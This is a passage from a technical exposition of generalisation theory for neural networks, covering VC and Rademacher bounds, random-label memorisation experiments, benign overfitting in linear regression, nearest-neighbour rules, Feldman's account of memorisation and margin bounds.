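Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, which gives a much smaller limit. A fixed architecture with $W$ weights of $b$ bits each can represent at most $2^{bW}$ classifiers, so its VC dimension is at most $bW$. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, prove a version that also lets the connections vary, which adds a term of order $W\log W$ to the bound. For a billion weights of 16 bits, $bW$ is $1.6\times10^{10}$, about 80 times smaller than the figure for hard attention. The bound $bW$ holds for any kind of attention.

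The bound for a finite class then falls below 1 only with more than about 5.5 billion independent examples. Suppose this transformer is trained on ten trillion tokens, cut into sequences of 4,096. If each sequence counts as one independent example, there are 2.4 billion examples and the bound on the gap is 1.51.

### Networks built to fit any labels

A VC dimension of $d$ guarantees only that the class shatters some set of $d$ points, which may look nothing like the training data. Other results cover every set of points, or every set that meets a mild condition.

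Zhang and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with two layers and $2m+q$ weights can fit any labels on any $m$ different inputs with $q$ coordinates. First choose $q$ weights that map the inputs to $m$ different numbers on a line, $z_1<z_2<\dots<z_m$. Give the network $m$ hidden units and place their thresholds $b_j$ so that $b_1<z_1<b_2<z_2<\dots<b_m<z_m$. The score is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m} w_j\max(z-b_j,\,0).$$

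At $z_1$ only the first unit is active, so $w_1$ alone sets the score. At $z_2$ the second unit is active too, so $w_2$ can offset the first unit's contribution. Each later input activates one more unit, whose weight can adjust the score in the same way. For inputs at 1, 2 and 3 with thresholds at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, scores of +1, −1 and +1 require $w_1=2$, $w_2=-8$ and $w_3=16$.

For 50,000 images with 2,352 numbers each, this construction takes 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network, one of the image classifiers that Zhang and colleagues trained on such images. It also takes 50,000 hidden units, but other constructions need far fewer. Vardi and colleagues cite a result of Bubeck and coauthors that $4\lceil m/q\rceil$ hidden ReLUs can fit any labels on $m$ inputs in general position ($\lceil\cdot\rceil$ means rounding up). For 50,000 images this gives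 88 units. The network with 512 hidden units can fit any labels on up to 301,056 such inputs, so its VC dimension is between 301,056 and about 38 million. Even if it were 301,056, the VC bound would be below 1 only with more than 13 million images.

Deeper networks need fewer weights. Vardi and colleagues proved that a ReLU network only 12 units wide can fit any labels on $m$ inputs that are not too close together, using about $\sqrt m$ weights, up to logarithmic factors. They map the inputs to a line, as Zhang and colleagues do, and then divide them into groups. For 50,000 inputs, this gives roughly 880 groups of 57. Two large whole numbers for each group store its inputs and their labels one after another. Given an input, the network selects the numbers for that input's group, extracts the stored inputs in turn until one matches, and outputs the label stored with it.

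No construction can use many fewer weights, because a ReLU network with $W$ weights has VC dimension at most of order $W^2$, so fitting every labelling of $m$ points takes at least on the order of $\sqrt m$ weights. The condition on distances is also necessary. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that fitting any labels on arbitrary inputs takes a number of weights proportional to $m$.

Using fewer weights requires greater precision. In the example with 50,000 inputs, the numbers that store a group of inputs would each need more than 2,000 binary digits. The VC dimension is at most $bW$, so a fixed architecture with 32-bit weights needs at least 1,563 of them to shatter 50,000 points.

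Networks can trade width for depth when fitting arbitrary labels. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (Yang and Yang, 2026) shows that a network can fit any labels on $m$ separated points if its width times its depth is about $\sqrt m$, and that this product is close to the minimum.

The existence of such networks doesn't mean that training would find them, or that they would predict well. *Generalizability of Memorization Neural Networks* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that for almost any distribution there is a memorising network with about $\sqrt m$ weights that generalises badly. It also proves that for any fixed width there is a distribution, with more input coordinates than that width, on which no memorising network of that width generalises.

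### The random-label experiment

In 2016, Zhang and colleagues replaced every label of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with one drawn at random, then trained several standard networks with the same settings as for the true labels. The table gives their results without weight decay or random cropping. With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Weights | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
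|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 99.82% | 76.07% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 99.34% | 50.51% | 10.61% |

For Inception, the generalisation gap is 14 percentage points with the true labels and 90 with the random ones. Training took only a few times longer with random labels. The networks also fitted images made entirely of random pixels, and Inception began to fit those sooner than it did real images with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random-pixel images are easier to fit because they lie further apart than real images of the same kind of object.

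When only some of the labels were randomised, Inception still fitted every training label at each noise level. Its test error rose steadily with the share of random labels until it reached 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The network could therefore use the remaining true labels while memorising the false ones.

A larger Inception network trained on ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, fitted 95.20% of the random labels. Its accuracy on test images was 0.11%, about the same as guessing. With weight decay and dropout, which switches off random units during training, the network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels.

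The class $H$ contains every function the network can compute, but training may reach only a small part of it. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe this as a distinction between nominal and effective capacity. Restricting $H$ to the reachable classifiers would give a smaller growth function and a tighter bound, but the restricted class would still have to include the classifiers that fit random labels, because the networks reached them through ordinary training with unchanged settings.

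### Later experiments

Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the ImageNet experiment, training Inception on shuffled labels for 250 passes through the data. For each class they recorded which connections carried unusually large signals, then measured how much these patterns differed between classes. The average difference was 0.008 in an untrained network, 0.012 after training on shuffled labels and 0.365 after training on the correct ones. The networks have the same architecture, and therefore the same VC dimension, even though the difference is about thirty times larger after training on correct labels than after training on shuffled ones.

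Some networks cannot memorise their data. In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), an LSTM, which reads sequences one step at a time, lacked the capacity to fit all its random labels even when trained for longer.

A network also stores details of individual images when it trains on correct labels. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) gave each ImageNet image a fixed random label in addition to its correct one, then trained a vision transformer on the correct labels only. A single extra layer learned to predict the random labels from the network's internal representation of each image, without affecting the rest of the network. By the end of training, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The same layer failed when given the representations of an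 untrained network.

Becker and colleagues then added a penalty that pushed the network to discard this memorised information about individual images. On ImageNet, test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the penalty lowered a different network's test accuracy but not its training accuracy.

How much a trained network can memorise also depends on how well it is trained. In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) quote two earlier estimates of how much transformers can memorise, about 2 and about 3.6 bits per weight. If those rates held for labels, a transformer with a billion weights could fit random two-class labels on at least about two billion inputs.

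Basareh and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts, such as invented pairs of places and capitals, to find the narrowest network that learned every fact. They tuned extensively and trained for up to 40,000 passes over the data. Between 45 and 49,920 facts, the required width grew in proportion to the logarithm of the number of facts. The total number of weights grew faster, because the network also has a table with one row of weights for each entity and relation, and that table grew with the number of facts. The researchers attribute the lower capacities in some earlier work to short training and limited tuning. An experiment may therefore underestimate what a class of networks can fit.

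### Why fitting random labels makes the bound vacuous

Suppose a class shatters the $m$ inputs in its training sample. Adding another $m$ inputs cannot reduce the number of labellings, so $\Pi(2m)\ge2^m$. The VC inequality then gives

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac8m\ln\frac{4\,\Pi(2m)}{\delta}}\;\ge\;\sqrt{\frac8m\cdot m\ln2}=\sqrt{8\ln2}\approx2.35.$$

The sample size cancels out, so the bound on the gap is at least 235% however many examples there are. The bound for zero training error is

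$$\varepsilon=\frac2m\log_2\frac{2\,\Pi(2m)}{\delta}\;\ge\;\frac2m\cdot m=2,$$

or at least 200%. If the class also shatters some set of $2m$ points, the two limits rise to at least 333% and 400%.

Zhang and colleagues tried very few of the possible random labellings, so they did not prove that the networks shatter the training images. But the bound stays vacuous even if a class can fit only a tiny share of the labellings. There are about $10^{15,051}$ ways to give two labels to 50,000 images. With $\delta=0.05$, the general bound falls below 1 only if $\Pi(100{,}000)$ is less than about $10^{2,712}$. The bound would therefore be vacuous even for a class that had only a one in $10^{12,000}$ chance of fitting a labelling drawn at random.

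The experiment used ten classes, but the growth function counts labellings with two. We can get a two-class task by splitting the ten classes into two groups of five. A network that fits random ten-class labels also fits the resulting random two-class labels, so the same reasoning applies.

To bound the error on the original ten-class task, the proof of the VC inequality needs only the number of different patterns of right and wrong answers. If a network can fit every ten-class labelling, it can be right on any chosen subset of the images and wrong on the rest. That gives $2^m$ patterns, so the limits of 235% and 200% apply again. If it can fit only half of the labellings, there are at least about $2^{0.47m}$ patterns. The general bound is then at least 161% and the zero-error bound at least 94%, both above the 90% error expected from random guessing among ten classes.

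An imperfect fit leads to a similar result. Suppose a network can match any two-class labelling of $m$ images on at least 95.2% of them, the share that Inception reached on ImageNet. Each labelling it produces matches at most about $2^{0.28m}$ labellings this closely, so it must produce at least about $2^{0.72m}$ to cover all $2^m$ possible labellings. The general bound is then at least 200%.

### Rademacher complexity

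Rademacher complexity measures directly how well a class fits random labels on a given sample. Let each classifier output +1 or −1, and let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_m$ be independent random labels, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of $H$ on the sample is

$$\hat R_S(H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{h\in H}\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sigma_i h(x_i)\Big].$$

The sum compares a classifier's outputs with the random labels. It equals $m$ if they all agree and is close to zero if about half do. A class with one member has complexity 0, and a class that shatters the sample has complexity 1. Becker and colleagues state the corresponding generalisation bound, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every $h$ in the class:

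$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+\hat R_S(H)+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

This bound is tighter than the VC inequality. For a class that shatters 50,000 examples, with $\delta=0.05$, it limits the gap to 1.018, while the VC inequality gives a limit of at least 2.35. It is still vacuous, because the complexity term alone is 1 and the gap can never exceed 1.

A single successful fit to random labels is strong evidence that the complexity is close to 1. Changing one random label changes the best possible agreement by at most $2/m$, so the best agreement is nearly the same for almost all random labellings. By McDiarmid's inequality, if the complexity on 50,000 examples were below 0.976, a perfect fit to random labels would have a probability of less than one in a million. Zhang and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the complexity of these networks is approximately 1.

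### The bound for Inception on CIFAR-10

If the Inception network can fit at least half of the two-class labellings of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, its VC dimension is at least 25,000. The VC bound would then require at least 1.1 million images to fall below 1, which is 22 times the size of the training set. If the VC dimension is about equal to the number of weights, the bound requires about 72 million images. The theorem for ReLU networks allows a VC dimension several times larger than the number of weights, because it includes a factor for depth.

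Alternatively, counting the classifiers that 32-bit weights can represent gives at most $2^{52,780,864}$, and the finite-class bound falls below 1 at about 18 million images. This calculation works for two or ten classes and needs no estimate of the VC dimension. With the 50,000 images that Zhang and colleagues used, the bound on the gap is about 1,900%, while the network's measured gap with true labels was 14.25%.

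## How a classifier from a shattering class can still generalise

Someone could argue from the random-label experiments that the network will predict badly on new images. Because it can fit any labels, it would have reached zero training error even if the labels had nothing to do with the images, so its perfect fit is no evidence that it has found a pattern.

If a class shatters the training inputs, zero training error alone carries no information about true error, but it doesn't follow that the classifier generalises badly. If the class also shatters larger sets that include those inputs, it contains perfect fits that label the extra inputs in every possible way, right and wrong. The learner returns only one of these fits, and which one depends on the learning method and the data, neither of which shattering describes. The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't show that the classifier generalises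 badly either, because it shows only that each learner fails on *some* distribution.

The same holds for neural networks. Yu and colleagues, who proved that almost every distribution has memorising networks that generalise badly, also give a polynomial-time algorithm that builds ones that generalise well. It works if inputs with different labels are at least some minimum distance apart and the sample is large enough. For $m$ training examples, the network has on the order of $m^2$ weights per input coordinate, or about six trillion in total for 50,000 images of 2,352 numbers each. For some distributions, the required sample also grows exponentially with the number of coordinates.

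### A threshold with a table of exceptions

A small example shows that some classifiers that fit their training data perfectly generalise well and others badly. The input is a random number between 0 and 1. The correct label is + from 0.5 upwards and − below, but noise flips each label with probability 10%, in both the training sample and new examples. The best possible classifier therefore has a true error of 10%.

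Each classifier in the class consists of a threshold, a choice of which side gets +, and a finite table of exceptions. It gives each input in the table its stored label and uses the threshold to label every other input. The tables alone give the class an infinite VC dimension.

The learner picks a threshold from the data and then enters every training example that the threshold gets wrong into the table, so its training error is zero. Suppose it puts the threshold at 0.525. A new input matches a table entry with probability zero, so the threshold decides its label. On 97.5% of inputs the threshold gives the correct label and only noise makes it wrong. On the remaining 2.5% it gives the incorrect label and only noise makes it right. The true error is

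$$0.975\times0.1+0.025\times0.9=0.12.$$

The same class contains a classifier that swaps the sides of the threshold at 0.5 and uses a table to correct the roughly 90% of training examples that the swapped threshold gets wrong. This classifier also has zero training error, but its true error is 90%. Any bound on the gap between training and true error that holds for every classifier in the class at once must therefore be at least 0.9, however many training examples there are. The bound is correct, but the gap for the learner's classifier is only 0.12.

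Moving the threshold produces classifiers that all have zero training error but whose true errors take every value between 10% and 90%. These classifiers can be distinguished by the threshold's training error *before* the learner adds the table. Thresholds with a choice of which side is positive have VC dimension 2, so if the threshold gets 12% of 10,000 training examples wrong, the VC inequality with $\delta=0.05$ limits its true error to 26%. The table changes predictions only on a set of inputs with probability zero, so the same limit holds for the finished classifier. A trained neural network is not already divided into a rule and its exceptions in this way.

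Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the gap of a classifier with zero training error can't be smaller than the noise level, however much data there is. A bound on the gap can still be informative. With 10% noise, for example, a bound of 15% is still possible, and it would be informative for two equally common classes. Their conclusion that bounds on the gap must be vacuous in this situation is therefore too strong. But a useful bound has to be precise, since a method that overestimates the gap by a factor of five would give 60% for the classifier above.

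### Nearest neighbours

The nearest-neighbour rule is a practical learner that memorises its training data. It can produce any labelling of any finite set by storing the points with those labels, so the class of classifiers it can return has infinite VC dimension. Yet Thomas Cover and Peter Hart proved in 1967 that, as the sample grows, its true error approaches a limit of at most $2R(1-R)$, where $R$ is the lowest error any classifier could achieve.

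To see why, let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that input $x$ has the label +. In a large sample the nearest stored example is so close to $x$ that its label is + with almost the same probability. The rule is wrong when the two labels differ, which happens with probability $2\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))$. The best classifier is wrong at $x$ with probability $r(x)$, the smaller of $\eta(x)$ and $1-\eta(x)$. Averaging over inputs gives

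$$\mathbb E[2r(1-r)]=2R-2\,\mathbb E[r^2]\le 2R(1-R),$$

because the average of a square is at least the square of the average.

The two sides are equal when the noise rate is the same for every input. At a uniform 10%, the limit is 18%, as in von Luxburg and Schölkopf's example. If half the inputs have noiseless labels and the other half have 20% noise, $R$ is still 10%, but the limit falls to 16%.

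Cover and Hart assumed that the inputs have a density and that $\eta$ is continuous almost everywhere. Devroye (1981), in *On the Inequality of Cover and Hart in Nearest Neighbor Discrimination*, proved the result without either condition, for every distribution over inputs with finitely many coordinates. The proof requires showing that $\eta$ at the nearest neighbour approaches $\eta$ at $x$. One of his two proofs, due to Charles Stone, replaces $\eta$ with a continuous function that is close to it on average.

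The theorem gives no required sample size, and no sample size could work for every distribution. Its result for the true error follows directly from the fact that each prediction depends on a nearby example, without any comparison between training error and true error.

### Rules that limit the damage from noise

Label noise makes the nearest-neighbour rule less accurate because the rule gives a wrongly labelled example's label to every input closest to that example. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?*, Belkin, Hsu and Mitra (2018) study two rules that also fit every training label but limit the effect of each wrong label to a smaller region.

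The first rule divides the input space into triangles with training examples at the corners. In $n$ dimensions the pieces are simplices, which have $n+1$ corners. With labels written as 0 and 1, the rule predicts a value inside each triangle by linear interpolation between the corners and answers 1 if the value exceeds one half. If one corner of an equilateral triangle has the wrong label, the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on a third of the triangle and interpolation is wrong on a quarter. In 20 dimensions, the nearest-neighbour rule is wrong on about 5% of the simplex and interpolation on about one millionth.

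Several corners can be wrong at once, so the overall gain is smaller than these shares suggest. For uniformly distributed inputs and 10% noise everywhere, adding up all the combinations of wrong corners gives the errors that the two rules approach as the sample grows:

| Input dimensions | Nearest neighbour | Interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18% | 16.6% |
| 10 | 18% | 10.8% |
| 20 | 18% | 10.1% |

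Belkin and colleagues prove that, in the limit of very large samples, the gap between the classifier's error and the best possible error shrinks exponentially with the dimension, provided the label probabilities stay away from one half and vary smoothly within each class. In 20 dimensions, making the simplices small takes an enormous number of examples, and they note that their result does not remove this difficulty.

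Their second rule takes a weighted vote among the $k$ nearest training examples. An example at distance $t$ has weight proportional to $t^{-\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a fixed exponent (not the failure probability). The weight grows without limit as $t$ approaches zero, so at a training input that example's own label outweighs all the others and the rule fits it exactly. Suppose that in three dimensions, with $\delta=1$, one neighbour has the wrong label and ten neighbours at distance 1 have the right one. The rule predicts the wrong label only within 0.1 of the mislabelled example, a region with a thousandth of the volume of a ball of radius 1. With suitable $k$ and $\delta$, the rule's error approaches the best possible error in any fixed dimension. When the task is to predict a number, the error approaches that limit at the best possible rate for smooth functions.

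A classifier that memorises noisy labels disagrees with the best classifier at every wrongly labelled training example. As the sample grows, these points come arbitrarily close to every input, but the total probability of the regions around them tends to zero, so their effect on true error vanishes. Belkin and colleagues suggest that these points are one source of adversarial examples, inputs that a classifier mislabels because of a tiny, deliberate change.

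### Fitting noise in linear regression

Neural networks make predictions from weights rather than stored examples. Linear regression is the simplest model of this kind. It predicts a number $y$ as a weighted sum of the input's coordinates and measures error by the squared difference. With more weights than examples, many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly. A standard choice is the setting with the smallest norm, meaning the smallest sum of squared weights.

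*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this solution predicts almost as well as the best linear rule despite fitting all the noise. A special case illustrates the mechanism. The first coordinate has variance 1 and determines $y$, apart from noise of variance $\sigma^2$. There are also $p$ weak coordinates, each of variance $v$ and unrelated to $y$.

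If $p$ is much larger than $m$, the weak parts of the $m$ training inputs are nearly at right angles to one another, and each has squared length of about $pv$. To fit the noise $w_i$ in example $i$, the solution adds $w_i/(pv)$ times that example's weak part to the weights. This changes the prediction for example $i$ by about $w_i$ and hardly affects the other examples. A new input is also nearly at right angles to all of them. The noise stored in the weights changes its prediction by a random amount with variance

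$$m\sigma^2\cdot\frac{pv^2}{(pv)^2}=\sigma^2\,\frac mp.$$

With 1,000 examples and 100,000 weak coordinates, fitting all the noise adds about 1% of the noise variance to the test error. The strong coordinate corresponds to the threshold, and the weak coordinates to the table of exceptions. According to Sterkenburg and colleagues, Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin describe such solutions as a simple part plus a "spiky" part.

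The general theorem allows any variances $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ along the principal directions of the inputs. It uses two measures of how many directions remain after the first $k$:

$$r_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i}{\lambda_{k+1}},\qquad R_k=\frac{\big(\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i\big)^2}{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}.$$

Both $r_k$ and $R_k$ equal the number of remaining directions if these have equal variances, and are smaller otherwise. Let $k^*$ be the smallest $k$ for which $r_k$ is at least a certain constant times $m$. The error from fitting the noise is then $\sigma^2(k^*/m+m/R_{k^*})$, up to constant factors. The first term is the usual error from estimating $k^*$ weights, and the second generalises the $m/p$ of the special case.

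Fitting noise does harm when any of several conditions fails:

- **Too few weak directions.** With as many coordinates as examples and equal variances, the noise costs at least a constant fraction of $\sigma^2$, however large the sample.
- **Weak directions with too much total variance.** The smallest-norm solution then spreads the signal over coordinates that have nothing to do with $y$. In the special case, it shrinks the weight of the strong coordinate to about $m/(m+pv)$ of its correct value. With $v=0.0001$ that is 99%, but with $v=1$ it is 1%, so the solution fits the training data perfectly and predicts almost nothing.
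- **Variances that fall too fast.** For infinitely many directions with $\lambda_k=k^{-\alpha}\ln^{-\beta}(k+1)$, fitting the noise is harmless in the long run only if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta>1$. Bartlett and colleagues conclude that the effect is unusual in infinite dimensions and much more common when the number of dimensions is finite but far larger than the sample.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to deep networks. Very wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, but the inputs to that linear model break the theorem's independence assumption. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021), a survey since extended to cover work up to 2026, describes the core theory for linear models as well developed and a comprehensive theory for deep networks as still elusive. It doesn't treat the pretraining of large language models as a standard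 case, because these models often see their data only once or a few times and need not fit it closely.

### When memorising lowers the error

These results show that memorising can be harmless, but methods that don't memorise do just as well on the same problems. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) therefore asked why the most accurate image classifiers fit nearly every label. His answer is that real data contain many rare subgroups, such as photos of an unusual bird species from an odd angle, and the training set may include only one example of each.

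In his basic model, each subgroup is a single input. The learner knows the general spread of frequencies but not how frequent each input is, and it can't work out an input's label from the labels of other inputs. An input it sees exactly once may be an *outlier*, so rare that it will never appear again, or merely *atypical*, with a frequency of around $1/m$, and the learner can't tell which. Fitting the label makes the classifier right whenever the input recurs if it is atypical, and gains nothing if it is an outlier.

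Feldman proved that a learner's expected error exceeds the best achievable error by at least $\tau_1$ for each single-appearance example it fails to fit, where

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb E[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{m-1}]}{\mathbb E[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{m-1}]}$$

and $\alpha$ is a frequency drawn from the spread. Since an input of frequency $\alpha$ appears exactly once with probability proportional to $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{m-1}$, $\tau_1$ is the average frequency of the inputs seen once.

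In one of Feldman's examples, half of the probability lies on inputs of frequency $1/m$ and half on inputs of frequency $1/m^2$, and each label is a fair coin toss. A sample of $m = 50{,}000$ then contains about 25,000 outliers (frequency $1/m^2$) and about 9,200 atypical inputs (frequency $1/m$) that appear once. Memorising all of them lowers the error by about 9 percentage points compared with guessing, and nearly all of that gain comes from the 9,200 atypical inputs. A learner that knew the frequencies could skip the outliers with almost no increase in error.

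For a more realistic spread of item frequencies, Feldman uses Zipf's law, under which the $i$-th most common item has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. With 50,000 items and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples appear only once and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/m$. With ten classes, a learner that only guesses the labels of those examples has an error about 7 percentage points above the best achievable 15%.

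The conclusion depends on how the input frequencies are spread. If none lie near $1/m$, so that every input is either common or extremely rare, ignoring the examples that appear only once adds almost no error. Fitting noisy labels helps only if the observed label is still the most likely one. And where no input ever repeats, as with photographs, fitting an example helps only if the classifier also changes its predictions on similar inputs. The table of exceptions doesn't do this, so memorising doesn't improve its predictions on new inputs. Feldman argues that neural networks probably do, because they treat inputs with similar internal representations alike.

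The argument also explains one way the classical bounds fail as a guide to learning. A capacity-based bound adds a penalty for every memorised label. It has to hold even if all the examples that appear only once are outliers, so a learner that minimised the bound would fit none of them.

Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) by measuring how much more likely a network is to classify an example correctly when it is in the training set than when it is left out. Averaged over the sample, this difference equals the expected generalisation gap. The examples with large differences were a mixture of mislabelled images, outliers and correctly labelled but unusual images, and removing them from the training set made the networks noticeably less accurate. They also found that many of these examples improved accuracy on visually similar test images.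 These results support the theory's claim about atypical examples, but they don't show that fitting mislabelled ones helps.

Training methods that protect privacy offer indirect evidence that memorisation can improve accuracy, since they prevent a network from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites drops in accuracy with these methods from 99.2% to 98% on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on the house numbers of SVHN. But the methods also add random noise during training, which could lower accuracy by itself. Becker and colleagues raised a network's accuracy on ImageNet by adding a penalty that made it discard details of individual images, so not everything a network stores is useful.

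Fitting noise can be necessary for the best predictions even without rare subgroups. In *Memorize to Generalize*, Cheng, Duchi and Kuditipudi (2022) study linear regression with more coordinates than examples, where all coordinates have equal variance. With twice as many coordinates as examples, a signal of size 1 and noise variance 0.01, the best predictor has a training error of about 0.0002, one-fiftieth of the noise variance. Any method that fits the data much less closely predicts worse. An exact fit also has a slightly higher prediction error than the best predictor, by about 0.0004, so the best predictor fits nearly all of the noise.

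### Does training prefer simple classifiers?

The threshold, nearest-neighbour and smallest-norm methods all have a built-in preference among perfect fits. Nobody designed such a preference into neural networks, but a popular explanation is that training favours simple functions anyway. Gradient descent on a linear model does return the smallest-norm fit when started from zero. Belkin proposes, as a general principle, choosing the smoothest function that fits perfectly. Wilson argues that neural networks favour functions with low Kolmogorov complexity, which are those a short computer program can compute. A preference for simple functions would also explain why error can fall as networks grow, because a larger class contains every function in the smaller one, so its smoothest perfect fit is at least as smooth.

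In the threshold example, a learner can generalise by preferring simpler classifiers. With 10,000 training examples, the good classifier needs a table of about 1,200 exceptions and the bad one about 9,000. A learner that returns the perfect fit with the shortest table will choose a good threshold, because the table has one entry for each mistake the threshold makes.

Suppose we divide the interval from 0 to 1 into a billion cells, assign each a random sign, and flip the correct labels in the cells with a minus sign. Every threshold then needs about 5,000 exceptions, and the classifier with the shortest table has a true error of about 50%. A learner whose rules were thresholds multiplied by the same signs would do as well on the flipped labels as the threshold learner did on the original ones. If its programming language had those signs built in, its classifiers would also be just as short.

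Sterkenburg and colleagues find the simplicity explanation incomplete. VC theory proves a link between the capacity of a *class* of classifiers and the generalisation gap, so a small class of individually complicated classifiers gets the same guarantee as a small class of simple ones. The new explanations concern the simplicity of a *single* classifier, which depends on the language used to describe it. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem connecting this kind of simplicity to generalisation. They argue that calling the preference for simple classifiers "Occam's razor" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a general principle.

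Bounds based on weight norms use the norm to pick out a class and then apply uniform convergence to it, so they still concern a class rather than an individual classifier. Bounds based on description length do apply to individual classifiers, on any distribution, provided the description language is fixed before seeing the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that such a bound is tight only if the classifiers that fit the data happen to have short descriptions in that language, which is an assumption about the learning problem. They are right, but a short description found for a particular trained network still guarantees a small generalisation gap, though the bound does not explain why a short description should exist.

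They discuss three ways of answering that question and endorse none. The first is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen defends a preference for simple laws as a basic principle of reasoning that has no deeper justification. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that the success of machine learning might be evidence for a simple world, but object that an assumption inferred from that success can't then explain it.

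Another possibility is that the data are simple because of how people collect and sort them. People building a photograph benchmark, for example, select the images and sort them into a few distinct categories. This explanation is weaker for text taken from the internet with little selection.

The third answer explains generalisation by the structure of each kind of data instead of by a single principle. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that natural images share particular statistical regularities, such as power-law correlations, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. Damien Teney and colleagues found that the simplicity preference of standard ReLU networks is close to ideal for classifying images but not for data in tables. This answer fits the no-free-lunch theorem best, since it identifies the distributions on which a learner should succeed, and experiments can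 test it. The explanation must also involve how the labels depend on the images, because Zhang and colleagues' networks predicted no better than chance after training on the same images with random labels.

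## Bounds based on margins and weight norms

If training returns a classifier from a much smaller class than the one the architecture defines, a bound for the smaller class would be tighter. But we must fix the class before seeing the data, and we learn which small class contains the classifier only after training.

### Structural risk minimisation

Vapnik and Chervonenkis's solution was to list classes in advance, each containing the one before, $H_1\subset H_2\subset\dots$, and to prove a bound for all of them at once. An equal split of the failure probability $\delta$ works for a finite list. For an infinite list, give class $i$ the share $\delta P(i)$, where the numbers $P(i)$ add up to at most 1, such as $P(i)=1/(i(i+1))$. If class $i$ has VC dimension $d_i$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every $i$ and every $h$ in $H_i$,

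$$L_D(h)\le L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac8m\Big(d_i\ln\frac{2em}{d_i}+\ln\frac4\delta+\ln\frac1{P(i)}\Big)}.$$

The last term accounts for choosing the class after seeing the data. Structural risk minimisation returns the classifier with the smallest right-hand side. Valle-Pérez and Louis compare the choice of $P$ to a bet, because the bound is tighter if the learner ends up in a class to which $P$ gives a large share.

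Suppose the inputs are numbers and class $i$ consists of the signs of polynomials with $i$ coefficients, so that $d_i=i$. The table uses 10,000 examples, $\delta=0.05$ and invented training errors.

| Coefficients | Training error | Bound on the gap | Limit on true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30% | 0.170 | 47% |
| 20 | 5% | 0.367 | 42% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.717 | 73% |

Structural risk minimisation picks 20 coefficients. The price of choosing adds less than one percentage point in each row.

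Sorting neural networks into nested classes by size doesn't help with a large network that memorises, because the smallest class containing it is the whole architecture. Sorting by the size of the weights doesn't lower the VC dimension for linear classifiers, because halving every weight changes no labels. The size of the weights matters only relative to the margin.

### Shattering with a margin

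Suppose a classifier gives each input $x$ a score $f(x)$ and predicts the label from the score's sign. Its margin on an example with true label $y=\pm1$ is $yf(x)$, which is positive when the predicted label is correct. A class of score functions shatters a set of points with margin $\gamma$ if, for every labelling, some function in the class has a margin of at least $\gamma$ on every point. The fat-shattering dimension at $\gamma$ is the size of the largest such set. The usual definition also lets each point have its own reference level in place of 0, which doesn't affect the result below.

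Consider linear scores $f(x)=w\cdot x$, where the weight vector $w$ has length at most $B$ and the inputs have length at most $R$. Suppose this class shatters $k$ points with margin $\gamma$. For any labelling, adding up the $k$ margins gives

$$k\gamma\le w\cdot\sum_{i=1}^k y_ix_i\le B\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^k y_ix_i\Big\|.$$

If we choose the labels by coin flips, the cross terms in the squared length of the sum average to zero, so the squared length is at most $kR^2$ on average. Some labelling therefore gives a sum no longer than $R\sqrt k$. Hence $k\gamma\le BR\sqrt k$, or

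$$k\le\Big(\frac{BR}{\gamma}\Big)^2.$$

This bound does not depend on the number of coordinates. Linear classifiers with no constant term on a million coordinates have VC dimension 1,000,000, but with $B=R=1$ they can shatter at most 100 points with a margin of 0.1.

### The margin bound

The training margin error $L_S^\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin below $\gamma$. It includes examples that the classifier gets right only narrowly. For linear classifiers, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

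$$L_D(w)\le L_S^\gamma(w)+\frac{2BR}{\gamma\sqrt m}+3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

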